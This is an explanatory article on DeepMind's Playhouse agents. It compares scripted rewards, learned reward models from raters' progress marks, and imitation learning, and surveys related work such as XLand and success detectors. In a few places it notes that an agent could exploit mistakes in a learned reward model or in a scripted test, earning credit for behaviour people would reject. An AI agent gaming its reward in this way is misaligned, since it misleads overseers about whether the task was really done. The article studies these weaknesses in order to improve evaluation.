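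### Judgements about unfinished tasks

A rater who marks picking up the duck as progress is partly predicting what will follow. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models such judgements as the sum of the reward earned so far and the value the rater expects from the agent's current situation. A person holding the duck usually goes on to shelve it, so a rater may well credit the solver in advance with some of the value of shelving it. The rater would then give the same credit to an agent that picks up ducks and stands still.

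Short-term judgements can also count against a sensible plan. If the solver moves a ball that is blocking its way to the duck, a rater who follows the instructions literally will place a negative mark, because the solver has picked up the wrong object. The scripted Lift test has the same flaw. Unlike the program, a human rater can withhold the mark, but only if the reason for moving the ball is visible when the rater decides. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents* warns that agents trained this way may avoid an action that raters often mark as a regression, even when it is the only route to the goal. Judgements over longer stretches would help, but the agent would then receive feedback less often.

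### Teaching the network to read the request

The reward model has the same architecture as the agent, with one extra output for the utility, and it starts from the weights of an agent trained by behavioural cloning. It takes the same images and text as the agent and does not use the simulator's record of object positions, which a scripted reward relies on.

The team trained the reward model on two other objectives alongside the IBT loss, all with equal weight. One was behavioural cloning, so the network continued to predict what human solvers do. The other was a matching task, in which the network sees an image and a piece of text and has to tell whether they come from the same episode. Both give the network practice in connecting words with objects, and neither needs human judgements.

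Solvers in the recordings usually try to do what the setter asked, so picking something up tends to earn a positive mark whatever the request was. A network trained only on these marks could therefore score well by rewarding competent-looking movement and ignoring the words. To prevent this, the team generated an artificial failure from an episode with a probability of 0.33. They replaced either the setter's instruction with one from another episode, or something the solver had typed with another solver's words. For example, a video of a duck being put on a shelf might accompany a request to count the chairs. The movements are unchanged, so the network can detect the failure only from the text.

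These artificial failures are easy to produce, but most are crude. People's requests often depend on a detail, such as which of two candles the setter means, and a randomly chosen instruction will seldom produce a failure that gets only that detail wrong. The model has to learn about these near misses from the marks. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* adds that artificial failures have to be physically plausible, or they may introduce flaws that an agent can exploit.

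On recordings the reward model had not trained on, its rewards often matched the marks. In one episode, the setter wanted a row of yellow fruits, and the reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and fell when it grabbed a red one. In another, when the team replaced the agent's correct answer to a question with wrong ones, the reward turned negative and was lower for incoherent answers than for plausible mistakes. These are selected examples and don't give an error rate.

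### Predicting the marks directly

The team also tried a simpler approach, using an autoregressive model, which predicts the next mark from earlier ones. At every time step, the model estimated the probability that a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none. During the agent's training, the team sampled a mark from these probabilities and used it directly as a reward of 1, −1 or 0. Agents trained this way improved on behavioural cloning but did significantly worse than agents trained with the IBT model.

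The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the timing of the marks may have contributed. The agent receives about 3.75 observations a second, or roughly 1,100 in five minutes, and a rater marks about 14 of them. A rater who clicks a second late marks the wrong time step, so a model that predicts individual steps has to predict that delay too. The IBT loss mostly uses pairs of moments well to either side of a mark, so a late click changes few of them. Drawing rewards at random also adds noise that a smooth utility doesn't have.

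### Progress without human marks

Robotics researchers now train reward models on far more varied material, often without paying anyone to label it. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For a successful demonstration, they set the progress at frame $t$ of $T$ to $t/T$, so it rises evenly from zero to one. This doesn't work for a failed attempt, where progress may go up and down, so they also trained the model to pick the better of two recordings.

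The researchers compare whole trajectories, which DeepMind had avoided. They can do this because many of their pairs share one instruction and differ in outcome, for example an expert's demonstration and a robot's failure. When the two recordings in a pair come from different tasks, the researchers choose one of the two instructions, label the recording that matches it as better, and set the other's progress to zero. They also play part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work, and label its progress as falling. On their tests, the model was 32% better, in relative terms, than earlier models at telling successful attempts from poor ones.

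Labels based on time are easy to produce but often wrong about individual moments. If a robot spends half its time looking for a cup, these labels put it at half progress before it has touched anything. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* recommends models that can represent plateaus like this one, as well as setbacks. DeepMind's raters provide this information by leaving the search unmarked, but they have some 30,000 hours of video to mark. According to the survey, human annotators also notice things that elapsed time doesn't show, such as whether a grip is stable.

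### Training with a replayed setter

The reward model can score any episode, but the agent still needs someone to give it instructions. Current algorithms need too much experience and are too unstable to train live with people, so DeepMind mainly used "setter-replay". The simulator picks a recorded episode, rebuilds the house as it was and replays the setter's movements and messages step by step. The agent plays the solver and acts freely, and the reward model scores the result.

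The instructions are therefore real requests, in the words that people typed. But, as in the STS, the setter can't answer the agent's questions, and the next request arrives on the recording's schedule whether or not the agent has finished. The agent also meets only requests that somebody has already recorded. (The team tried trained agents as setters too, which removes some of these limits and adds others.)

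During this stage, the agent trained with both reinforcement learning and imitation, a combination the team calls BC+RL. It started from the behavioural-cloning weights, and half of every training batch came from recordings of people, from which it kept learning to predict human actions. The reinforcement-learning loss had half the weight of the cloning loss for movement and a fiftieth of it for language, but the weights alone don't determine each loss's influence because the losses differ in size. A small additional penalty discouraged the agent from changing how often it spoke.

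Each step of delay also multiplied a reward's value by 0.96. If a step is one of the agent's 3.75 decisions per second, a reward 4.5 seconds away counts for half, and one 30 seconds away for about 1%. An agent rewarded only when the duck reached the shelf would have had almost no incentive to cross the house and pick it up. Marks for partial progress provide rewards soon enough to influence what the agent does.

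### Why imitation comes first

DeepMind started from behavioural cloning because an untrained agent succeeds too rarely for human judgements to teach it much. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the example of one success in 1,000 trials. The paper's recorded interactions lasted 55 seconds on average, so at that rate a judge would watch for about 15 hours to see one success.

The paper points out that a verdict can't carry more information about the agent's behaviour than the entropy of the verdict, which measures how unpredictable it is. For a success rate $p$, the entropy in bits is

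$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A success-or-failure verdict provides an average of 0.011 bits of information when an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and 0.88 bits, or 77 times as much, when it succeeds 70% of the time. DeepMind's 2021 agent, described in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, succeeded in just over 70% of live interactions after learning only by imitation. People judging that agent could therefore distinguish good behaviour from bad far more often than people judging an agent that almost always failed.

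A judge can compare failed attempts. One may have ended closer to the duck than another, and marks for partial progress rely on such differences. The 2020 paper accepts that this gives an untrained agent something to learn from, but expects long stretches in which nobody can see any improvement, because an agent that twitches at random in a corner rarely does anything that deserves a mark.

The paper's more general argument uses the performance difference lemma, a result from reinforcement-learning theory. Write $\pi^*$ for an expert, such as a person, and $\pi$ for the agent. The difference between their average results is

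$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_{s} \pi^*(s) \sum_{a} \big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $\pi^*(s)$ is how often the expert gets into situation $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the result of taking action $a$ there and letting the agent carry on afterwards. The sum measures how far the agent falls behind the expert by comparing their choices in each situation the expert gets into. Situations that only the agent gets into don't appear in the sum.

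An expert often reaches the shelf with the duck in hand. An untrained agent almost never does, so it gets almost no feedback on what to do next. To get there regularly, it would already have to know how to find the duck, pick it up and carry it across the house. Behavioural cloning avoids this problem because the recordings show many such situations and what a person did in each. If the agent made the same choices as the expert in all of them, every term in the sum would be zero.

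Cloning is imperfect in practice because the agent makes small errors that lead to situations no human solver got into, where it has no example to follow. Marks on the agent's own episodes, and the recordings in which a second person takes over, cover some of these situations.

A trained reward model can score a million failed attempts without anyone watching, so human effort becomes a weaker reason to start with a competent agent. A competent starting agent is still needed, because the model has learned from people and from agents that already behave somewhat like them. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes such models as local, meaning that their scores are useful only for behaviour close to what raters have seen. For an agent moving at random, the scores could be badly wrong.

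## The Playhouse experiment: scripted and learned rewards compared

DeepMind trained its Playhouse agents with both kinds of reward in 2022. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares three of them:

| Agent | DeepMind's label | Source of reward | Instructions during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | BC | None | None |
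| Learned-reward agent | BC+RL | Reward model trained on raters' marks | Requests that people typed, replayed from recordings |
| Scripted-reward agent | BC+RL (scripted reward) | The six probe programs | Templates for the six probe tasks |

The learned-reward agent did better than the imitation agent on every test. The scripted-reward agent did well on its six tasks but poorly on requests from people. DeepMind takes this as evidence that scripted rewards are limited, but the agents also differed in ways other than their rewards.

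### What the learned reward added to imitation

The comparison between the imitation agent and the learned-reward agent is the better controlled of the two. On the Position task ("Put object X next to Y"), the imitation agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. The team continued training one copy by imitation alone and another with the learned reward added. The first copy's success rate didn't change, while the second's roughly doubled, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. Neither copy received a reward from the Position program.

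This result also suggests that criterion mismatch was not severe in this task. The learned reward came from people's marks, and the program uses a fixed distance. Training on the marks would not have doubled the program's score if people and the program had disagreed badly about which attempts put one object next to another. Training on the program may not improve people's marks in the same way, because an agent could still learn behaviour that the program passes and people reject.

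The learned-reward agent beat the imitation agent on all six probe tasks. With 71 million adjustable weights, it also beat an imitation agent with 165 million, both on the probes and on the Standardised Test Suite (STS), in which people judge how agents continue recorded scenarios. The team repeated the comparison at four sizes, from 5 to 165 million weights, scaling the reward model with the agent. The learned reward helped at every size, and the largest agent scored best. The benefit was bigger for instructions that required movement than for questions.

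For the STS, the team ran each agent ten times on each of 162 scenarios, for a total of 1,620 attempts per agent. Raters passed the learned-reward agent significantly more often than the imitation agent, and it also finished sooner. The difference in speed fits how the two agents learned. Cloning reproduces people's pace, and players were idle 69% of the time on average in the recordings described in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*. Reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, which encourages an agent to finish quickly. DeepMind notes that its imitation agents don't reliably take shortcuts.

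In live trials, people gave the learned-reward agent an average of 3.5 requests per five-minute episode and then reported whether the interaction had succeeded. The agent succeeded 89% of the time. The paper describes this as 93% of the human level in some places and 92% in others, which means human solvers succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time and the agent failed roughly three times as often as they did.

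The paper's text gives no live success rate for the imitation agent. A smaller version with 57 million weights succeeded in just over 70% of live trials in 2021. If the two sets of trials are comparable, the learned reward removed more than half the failures.

An agent could earn high learned rewards by memorising the recorded requests it practises on. To check for this, the team also measured the reward on recordings kept out of training, and the agent earned about as much on those. This check can't detect an agent that exploits mistakes in the reward model, because the same model does the scoring. People judge the results in the STS and the live trials, so those tests can detect this.

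### Two rounds of tower building

The team also used requests to build a tower to test whether a second round of human feedback would improve an agent further. People thought of many versions, such as towers made of particular objects or built in particular places.

The team recorded 55,000 episodes of people giving such requests to the imitation agent, had raters mark them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. It then recorded another 66,000 episodes with the new agent, added the new marks to the old ones, and trained again. In both rounds, the reward model and the agent started from the imitation agent's weights, so the second agent was not a further-trained version of the first.

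On a separate STS made from tower requests, the imitation agent succeeded 28% of the time, the first-round agent 57% and the second-round agent 72%. Human players succeeded 61% of the time. The human figure is an average, and the team's earlier review of failed human attempts found that many people run out of time or don't try, so a careful player might do much better than 72%.

The task stayed the same between the two rounds, so better rewards probably account for some of the second gain. By then, raters had seen how the first-round agent behaved, including mistakes that the imitation agent may never have made. But the 66,000 new episodes also contained new requests, and the team doesn't say whether it replayed them during the agent's training. If it did, the second agent also practised on more varied instructions.

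The paper reports no tower agent trained on a scripted reward. A program could have tested for a stack of some minimum height, and replaying the same human requests with that program as the reward would have been a useful comparison. (The team also mentions preliminary experiments on a question task, naming objects, but the sentence breaks off before giving a result.)

### The case against the scripted reward

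DeepMind published much less about the scripted-reward agent. Its scores appear only as bars in two charts. The team reports that the agent performs well on the probe tasks and scores poorly on the STS, but doesn't state in the text whether "poorly" means worse than the imitation agent.

To conclude from this that scripted rewards are to blame, three things have to be true:

1. The scripted-reward agent learned its six tasks.
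2. It failed at what people asked for.
3. It failed because its reward came from a program.

The first is true by the programs' own standard, but nobody reports showing those episodes to people, so we don't know how often a person would have agreed. For example, the agent might have learned to carry objects past each other without putting them down, which the Position program accepts. If raters rejected many episodes that the programs had passed, the scoring rule would be at least partly to blame.

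Scripted-reward agents probably do struggle in live interaction with people, but the evidence is indirect. DeepMind writes that these agents "struggle when interacting with humans", citing its chart of STS results. In the STS, people wrote the requests and judged the attempts, but nobody responded to the agent as it acted. The live results cover only the imitation agent, the learned-reward agent and human solvers.

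An agent's STS score also doesn't always predict how well it does in live trials. In an appendix, the team compares two agents trained on the learned reward, one with replayed human setters and the other with setters played by a trained agent. They did equally well in live trials, but the one trained with artificial setters did worse on the 162 scenarios. An agent with a low STS score may therefore do better in ordinary use than the score suggests. The scripted-reward agent would probably still do poorly with live partners, but nobody has published results for it.

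The third argument is the weakest because it uses a guess about instruction coverage to support a conclusion about rewards. The team writes that these agents score poorly "presumably because they cannot generalize to the variety of human interactions". That explanation concerns the instructions the agents had practised on, and would apply even if the programs had scored every attempt exactly as a person would.

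DeepMind's conclusion is easier to defend as practical advice, since scripted rewards usually come with narrow training, and an agent trained that way did badly on human requests, whatever the reason. But anyone trying to improve such an agent needs to know the reason, because better success tests and more varied instructions require different work.

### Two empty cells

The experiment changed the source of the reward and the source of the instructions at the same time:

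| | Templated instructions for six tasks | Requests that people typed |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted reward | Scripted-reward agent: good on the probes, poor on the STS | No agent |
| Learned reward | No agent | Learned-reward agent: better than imitation on the probes and the STS, 89% in live trials |

The imitation agent isn't in this table because it received no reward. The two agents trained with rewards are in opposite corners, so comparing them can't show how much each of the two causes contributed to the difference between them.

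Suppose $S$ is an agent's success rate with people. Then

$$S_{\text{learned, human}} - S_{\text{scripted, template}} = \big(S_{\text{learned, human}} - S_{\text{learned, template}}\big) + \big(S_{\text{learned, template}} - S_{\text{scripted, template}}\big)$$

The first difference on the right is the effect of changing the instructions, and the second is the effect of changing the reward. Both include the score of an agent that nobody trained. As an invented example, suppose the learned-reward agent succeeds 80% of the time and the scripted-reward agent 20%. If the missing agent scored 25%, the instructions would account for 55 of the 60 points and the reward for 5. If it scored 75%, those figures would be reversed. Using the other empty cell could divide the points differently, since a better reward might help more when the instructions are varied.

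The tasks and the presence of a partner also differed. The scripted-reward agent practised six kinds of task, while the recorded requests came from 25 prompts and from setters' free choice. The templated tasks had no human partner, whereas a replayed setter walks around and handles objects.

A probe program's reward also came only once, when the task succeeded, while the learned reward changed as the agent made progress. The paper lists only one set of training settings. If the scripted-reward agent used the same steep discount, it would have had trouble learning long sequences of actions, because the only reward came at the end. That wouldn't matter much for going to a nearby object, but it could for a request with several steps. A learned reward given only at the end of a task might have caused the same problem.

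### How to fill them

DeepMind could fairly easily have trained an agent on templated instructions with a learned reward, since it already had the templates and a reward model that could score any episode. Testing that agent on the STS would show how much the reward matters when the instructions are narrow. If the agent did as badly as the scripted-reward agent, narrow practice would be enough to explain the failure. If it did nearly as well as the learned-reward agent, the scripted reward programs would be the more likely cause.

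The grid-world comparison by Bahdanau and colleagues held the instructions fixed in this way, but it didn't test either agent on requests from people.

Nobody could completely fill the cell for a scripted reward with human requests, because most requests have no success test, but part of it could be filled. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* replayed human requests and used a program to check whether the first object the agent lifted was the one the human solver had lifted. The paper used this check only to monitor training, but it could serve as a scripted reward for real requests to lift things, in the words people typed. It would make some mistakes, such as failing an agent that lifted the aeroplane in the magenta-table episode, where the human solver lifted the keyboard.

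To test the effect of the number of tasks separately, the team could have trained another learned-reward agent using only the human requests from the six prompts matching the probe tasks. This would keep the human wording and the learned reward but restrict the agent to six kinds of task. A large drop in performance on the other STS scenarios would show that the range of tasks matters even when people choose the words and judge the results.

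The 2020 experiments contain a rough version of one such comparison. They used a reward from a discriminator, a network trained to tell human behaviour from an agent's. An agent earned more reward when its behaviour looked more human, and no rater's judgement of success went into the reward. According to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, raters passed three agents at these rates:

| Training | Success rate |
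|---|---|
| Imitation plus auxiliary exercises, such as matching text to images | 37% |
| The same plus the discriminator reward, with instructions from another agent | 47% |
| The same, with human setters replayed in half of the practice episodes | 57% |

The last two agents used the same kind of reward, so the ten-point difference between them came from the setters. This suggests that practice on human requests can help a lot even when the reward contains no human verdicts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the requests' wording, because replayed setters also move like people, and early in training the artificial setters often gave impossible instructions, which wasted practice time.

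### Whether the scripted-reward agent kept imitating people

What the scripted-reward agent's failure shows depends on whether the agent kept learning from recordings of people. It probably did, because the chart labels it "BC+RL (scripted reward)", and DeepMind uses "BC+RL" for agents that keep their cloning loss during reinforcement learning. But the text on the STS describes these agents only as trained by reinforcement learning and gives no separate details of how the team trained them.

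If the scripted-reward agent kept the cloning loss in the same proportions as the learned-reward agent, half of every training batch still showed people responding to ordinary requests, though the agent earned reward only on templated instructions. A score below the imitation agent's would then mean that the scripted training had damaged abilities the agent started with. For instance, it might have learned to treat any sentence containing "duck" as a command to lift a duck. A larger weight on the cloning loss, or a penalty for moving too far from the original policy, might fix this without changing the reward.

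If the agent trained on scripted rewards scored about the same as the imitation agent, the scripted training neither visibly harmed nor improved its performance with people. In that case, the agent became better at lifting a duck when told "Lift a duck", but this skill didn't carry over to requests in other words or for other tasks. DeepMind's phrase "cannot generalize" fits this outcome best, and "poorly" would also describe the imitation agent.

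If the agent did not keep the cloning loss, nothing in its training required it to keep understanding human requests once reinforcement learning began. Its failure would then be much less surprising, and it would differ from the learned-reward agent in one more way that the comparison would need to account for. The STS chart can help separate the first two possibilities, but it can't show how the team trained the agent.

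### A test closer to one agent's training

The STS suited the learned-reward agent, which had practised on replayed requests like those in the test scenarios. Its reward came from people who watched recordings and marked progress, much as STS raters do. Both the requests and the standard of success were new to the scripted-reward agent. That agent had a similar advantage on the probe tasks, because it had trained on exactly those tasks.

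The learned-reward agent nevertheless did well on the probes too. Going from human requests to the probes is much easier than the reverse, whatever the reward, so this result doesn't show that learned rewards transfer and scripted ones don't. People had often asked for objects to go next to other objects, so "Put object X next to Y" was a simple case of something the agent had practised. An agent that has practised only the simple case has no such preparation for "Form a triangle with blocks in play room".

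The scenarios were also harder than ordinary use. The team took them at random from sessions in which it had asked people to give the agent instructions they thought it would struggle with. The agents in its human-agent recordings had learned by imitation, so people were probably targeting the weaknesses of imitation agents. The learned reward's advantage over imitation may therefore be smaller on everyday requests. The results also don't show whether the scripted-reward agent could manage easy requests. The team had the 160 scenarios from *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, which included easy cases in every category, but it doesn't report a score for the scripted-reward agent on them.

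A breakdown of the existing results could narrow down the cause of the failures without new training. Some of the 162 requests closely resemble a probe task, such as "What is color of rack in living room". If the scripted-reward agent did well on those and badly on the rest, the range of tasks would be the main problem. If it also failed on those, the wording or the unfamiliar situation would be more likely causes. The published chart separates the results only into instructions and questions.

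### Later work in the Playhouse

No one appears to have published a replication of the three-agent comparison as of October 2026. Other researchers would find it difficult to replicate because DeepMind did not release the environment, the recordings or the rating tools behind the STS. The project also used more than 25 years of recorded interaction, by DeepMind's count.

In the closest follow-up, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) studied the rewards rather than the agents. They trained networks to judge whether an agent had done what someone asked in DeepMind's simulated house, using 546,887 recordings of tasks that involve movement, drawn from the STS and from human interactions. Their detector started from Flamingo, a model already trained on large amounts of images and text. Using human raters' answers, they trained it to answer questions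 about short clips, such as "Did the agent successfully place a cyan pointy object on the bed?"

Du and colleagues point out that learned reward models are often accurate only for tasks and conditions similar to those that people have labelled. A narrow range of instructions can therefore limit a learned reward as well as an agent. For example, a detector trained to recognise objects arranged in a row might have to judge whether objects form a circle. On tasks outside its training set, the Flamingo detector was more accurate than a model designed specifically for the STS.

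A detector like this could make a cleaner version of DeepMind's comparison possible. Like a probe program, it gives a yes-or-no result, but it can also detect whether an agent has fulfilled a request phrased in a person's own words. Researchers could train one agent with rewards from the probe programs and another with rewards from the detector, using the same templated instructions for both. The source of the reward would differ, but the tasks and the timing of the reward would be almost the same. Testing both agents on human requests would fill in the missing half of the comparison. Du and colleagues studied how well such detectors detect success but did not repeat the comparison of the three agents.

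## The variety of human instructions

DeepMind guessed that its scripted-reward agent couldn't generalise to the variety of people's requests. A person may ask for a familiar task in new words, describe a familiar object in an unfamiliar way, ask for a kind of task the agent has never practised, or ask for something ambiguous or impossible. Better language understanding might deal with new words and new descriptions. A new kind of task needs new practice and, if the reward is scripted, a new success test. An ambiguous or impossible request may have no single right result to test for.

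### Four kinds of variety

The appendix of *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints what setters typed in the 162 test scenarios, and all four kinds appear there.

The wording varies even when the task is familiar. The Count probe always uses the wording "How many X are there in the room". Ten requests in the list are for a count, but only one starts with "How many". The others include "Count bananas in pantry room", "Tell me the count of candles" and "What is the count of books in rack in living room?" Many setters wrote in rough English, as in "To go dining table in living room".

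The probes refer to an object by its name, but setters often described it by what it does or where it is. To carry out "Bring me 2 water swimming objects", the solver has to work out which toys in the house swim, and whether a boat counts. "Place the object which is used to dry next to sitting object" probably means a hairdryer and a chair. Another setter asked for the ball "which is not used for the tennis". This style came partly from DeepMind, which combined its prompts with one of ten modifiers. These told setters, for example, to refer to objects by location, to use words like "not", or to avoid the words "bed", "door" and "window". People who are trying to get something done may describe things more directly.

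Many of the tasks are also unlike any of the six probes. Setters asked for towers, triangles and rows, and for one object to be pushed with another ("Push the potted plant using the plate?").

Finally, some requests leave it unclear what would count as success. One setter typed "Eat two fruits which are in pantry room", but the solver's robot can only move, handle objects and type. A rater might accept an agent that picks up two fruits and holds them to its face, or one that replies that it can't eat. "Break the plate on the table?" has the same problem. In "Put the light object under the dining furniture in the living area", the light object could be a lamp, something pale or something that weighs little. More training tasks wouldn't settle these cases, because somebody would still have to decide what the setter would accept. These requests therefore involve criterion mismatch as well as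 instruction coverage.

### Sorting the requests

The list also shows how much of the test lay outside the six scripted tasks. The table below sorts the lines by type of task, regardless of wording. This sorting is original to this reference. The table counts all 163 lines of the printed list, one more than the number of scenarios DeepMind gives.

| Type of task | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
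| Same as one of the six probes | 29 | "Lift boat in pantry" |
| Putting things on, in or under other things | 28 | "Put the bin on top of dining table" |
| Making rows, shapes or towers | 38 | "Arrange four tissues in a row" |
| Bringing or handing over objects | 17 | "Hand over the plate?" |
| Touching, hitting or pushing | 17 | "Hit the book using another book" |
| Saying where something is | 11 | "Where is the pink ball?" |
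| Other questions, such as naming or comparing | 11 | "Name the objects which are in pantry room" |
| Everything else | 12 | "Stand far from me" |

The 29 matching requests consist of ten for Count, seven for Lift, six for Colour, three for Exist, two for Go and one for Position. The next 28 closely resemble Position requests. For example, when the setter asks for the bin to be put on the table, a solver that does so has also brought it within a metre of the table, so the Position program would normally pass it. But the program would also pass a solver that left the bin on the floor beside the table, which the setter would not accept.

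Of the requests, 18% match a probe, or 35% if requests related to Position count too. The other 106, or 65%, are for something else, though seven of these are debatable. For example, "Stand in between two chest which are in front of me" could count as a version of Go, and asking whether two drums have the same colour resembles Colour. Counting all seven as matches would raise the share only from 35% to 39%.

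Only 11 of the 29 matches identify the object as the templates do, by an ordinary noun alone or with a room. By this count, about 7% of the test resembled the scripted agent's practice in both the task and the way the object was identified.

An agent that understood every wording of the six tasks, but could do nothing else, would succeed on at most about 18% of the requests, or 35% on the generous count, even if its reward program always agreed with people. Narrow coverage is therefore enough to produce a poor result. These figures don't prove that it did so here, because the agent may also have failed at many of the matching requests.

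The ceiling isn't strict, because skills overlap. "Bring me two tissue rolls" requires going, lifting and going again, which the agent had practised separately. The agent may also have kept abilities it learned from imitation. The list may overstate how unusual people's requests are, since these setters were trying to challenge the agent. But only six of DeepMind's 25 ordinary prompts correspond to a probe, so most requests in a normal session would probably fall outside the six tasks too.

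### How many different instructions people give

In the earlier recordings from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, setters worked from 24 base prompts and typed 320,144 different messages in 610,608 episodes. They typed about one message per episode, so roughly half of the messages were distinct. The average message had 7.5 words and the longest had 29, but the whole vocabulary was only about 550 words, so most of the variety came from new combinations of common words.

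The researchers describe this as 320,144 unique tasks, which is an overcount. "Lift the duck", "please lift the duck" and a version with a typing error are different messages for the same task. Nobody has counted the distinct tasks, but there must be far fewer.

The same researchers also held out parts of their data to test the agents on requests they hadn't practised. They found that training on many kinds of request kept performance from falling quickly. The agents learned by imitation and from a discriminator's reward, so variety in training mattered even without a scripted reward.

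### Changing only the language

*Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* tested the effect of wording alone. The researchers trained agents with a scripted reward and templated instructions, then gave them instructions from people while keeping the task and the program that scored it the same.

In the putting task, the agent is in a small room with three movable objects, a bed and a tray. An instruction might be "Put a train on the bed". The program gives a reward of 1 if the train comes to rest on the bed and the agent has let go of it. If the agent puts an object in the wrong place, or the wrong object on the bed or tray, the episode ends with a reward of zero. An agent that puts a random object in a random place succeeds one time in six. Each agent trained for 30 million episodes, which took about three days.

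To collect human instructions, the researchers showed crowdworkers a room with one red object and a white bed or tray. The workers had to ask somebody to put the red object on the white one without mentioning colours or other properties. They wrote things like "Keep the cup in atub" and "Move the train toy onto the bed". The human instructions used 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates.

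The agents differed in how they turned text into numbers. Some used BERT, a language model that had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text, and the researchers kept its weights fixed. Some also had a cross-modal attention layer, which lets the agent relate individual words to parts of what it sees. A third ingredient was typing noise. During training, each character in a template had a 1% chance of turning into a neighbouring character on the keyboard. These are the success rates over 1,000 episodes:

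| How the agent reads text | Templates | Both nouns replaced by synonyms | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Word pieces, no pretraining | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Word pieces, no pretraining, typing noise | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| BERT, averaged over words | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| BERT, cross-modal attention | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| BERT, cross-modal attention, typing noise | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
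| People | not tested | not tested | 0.69 |

The success rate of the agent with random word vectors fell from 0.99 on scripted instructions to 0.39 on instructions phrased by people. A difference in scoring can't explain the drop, because the same program scored the agent on both sets of instructions. With BERT, cross-modal attention and typing noise, the success rate on people's instructions was 0.70.

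The language model does not account for all of that improvement. BERT with cross-modal attention reached only 0.43 without typing noise, while an agent with no pretraining reached 0.56 after training with it. The noise seems to do more than prepare the agent for typing errors, because it also raised the BERT agent's score on synonyms from 0.47 to 0.70, and those test sentences contained no errors. The researchers' explanation is that the extra attention layer overfits to the exact wording of the templates, and that noise makes this harder.

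People who carried out the same instructions succeeded 69% of the time, about the same as the best agent. The human figure is rough because it comes from five people. If each of them played twenty episodes of the task, the margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points. The researchers attributed the human failures to unclear instructions, objects that looked alike and, rarely, trouble with handling an object. "Put a toy on the bed" is ambiguous if all three objects could be toys, and some crowdworkers had misidentified the object, for example by calling a train a tractor. The researchers suggest that their best agent was close to perfect on the instructions that gave it a reasonable chance, but similar averages don't show that the agent and the people failed on the same instructions.

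A second task gave a similar result, though a different method did best. The agent had to find and lift one of two objects, drawn from 80 categories, so chance was 0.50. With random word vectors, the agent's success rate fell from 0.86 on templates to 0.48 on people's names for the objects. BERT without the attention layer or the typing noise scored 0.76, and people scored 0.75. Agents with no pretraining reached about 0.70 with typing noise.

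In this setting, most of the avoidable loss from wording disappeared without anyone judging the agent's behaviour. People wrote BERT's training text, but the reward was still a simple program.

We learn much less from the experiment about the other kinds of variety. People could name objects in their own way, but they couldn't describe them by colour or size, as Playhouse setters constantly did. They also all asked for the same task, because the researchers had told them to. A solver that has learned to put trains on beds gets no help from BERT in building a tower, even if BERT represents the word "tower" well.

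The Playhouse agent may also have had less trouble with wording than these agents did. If it started from the imitation agent's weights, as its label suggests, it had already learned from hundreds of thousands of human requests. In that case, it more likely failed mainly because of the range of tasks than because of unfamiliar words, unless the scripted training erased what it had learned.

### Millions of tasks from 200 conditions

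One response is to script many more tasks, as DeepMind did with XLand, a simulated world of ramps, platforms, coloured blocks and other players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) builds XLand's tasks from about 200 simple conditions, which avoids writing a separate program for each task. Each condition is that one thing is near, on, holding or seeing another, or that it isn't.

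A goal lists one or more options, and each option lists conditions that must hold together. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else see an opponent who isn't holding the yellow one. The reward at each moment is

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, and $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if condition $j$ of option $i$ holds and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is 1 only if every condition in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. With up to three options of three conditions each, 200 conditions produce more than $10^{18}$ different goals, each with its own success test.

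The training procedure chose which of these tasks the agents practised on. It ran each candidate task ten times with the current agent and with a player that acted at random. It kept tasks in which the agent clearly beat the random player but didn't yet score highly, and it adjusted the thresholds for both as training went on. This worked much better than sampling tasks uniformly, so a huge number of scripted tasks may not be enough if most are too easy or too hard to learn from.

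According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The researchers tested the agents on games kept out of training, including 42 they had designed by hand, such as hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward in every computer-generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for people. An agent needed to earn reward in only one of a game's 900 time steps to meet this standard, but there would be little reason to expect even that much from an agent trained on only six tasks.

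XLand shows that scripted rewards can cover a wide range of goals. Writing 200 conditions is a lot of work, but far less than writing $10^{18}$ programs. These goals are all of one kind, though, because each combines conditions that the program can already check. The objects come in three colours and four shapes, and a program defines "near". Conditions about physical relations can't score an answer to "What are you noticing at right now?", and scoring a row of tissues would need a new condition for straightness. Nobody in these tests phrased a goal in their own words either. An XLand agent given the Playhouse list would face problems that were missing from its training.

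### Human requests with programmed rewards

The Playhouse experiment had no agent that combined a scripted reward with requests that people made up. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) comes fairly close to this combination. SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games from the screen image with a virtual keyboard and mouse, and the Playhouse is one of its training environments.

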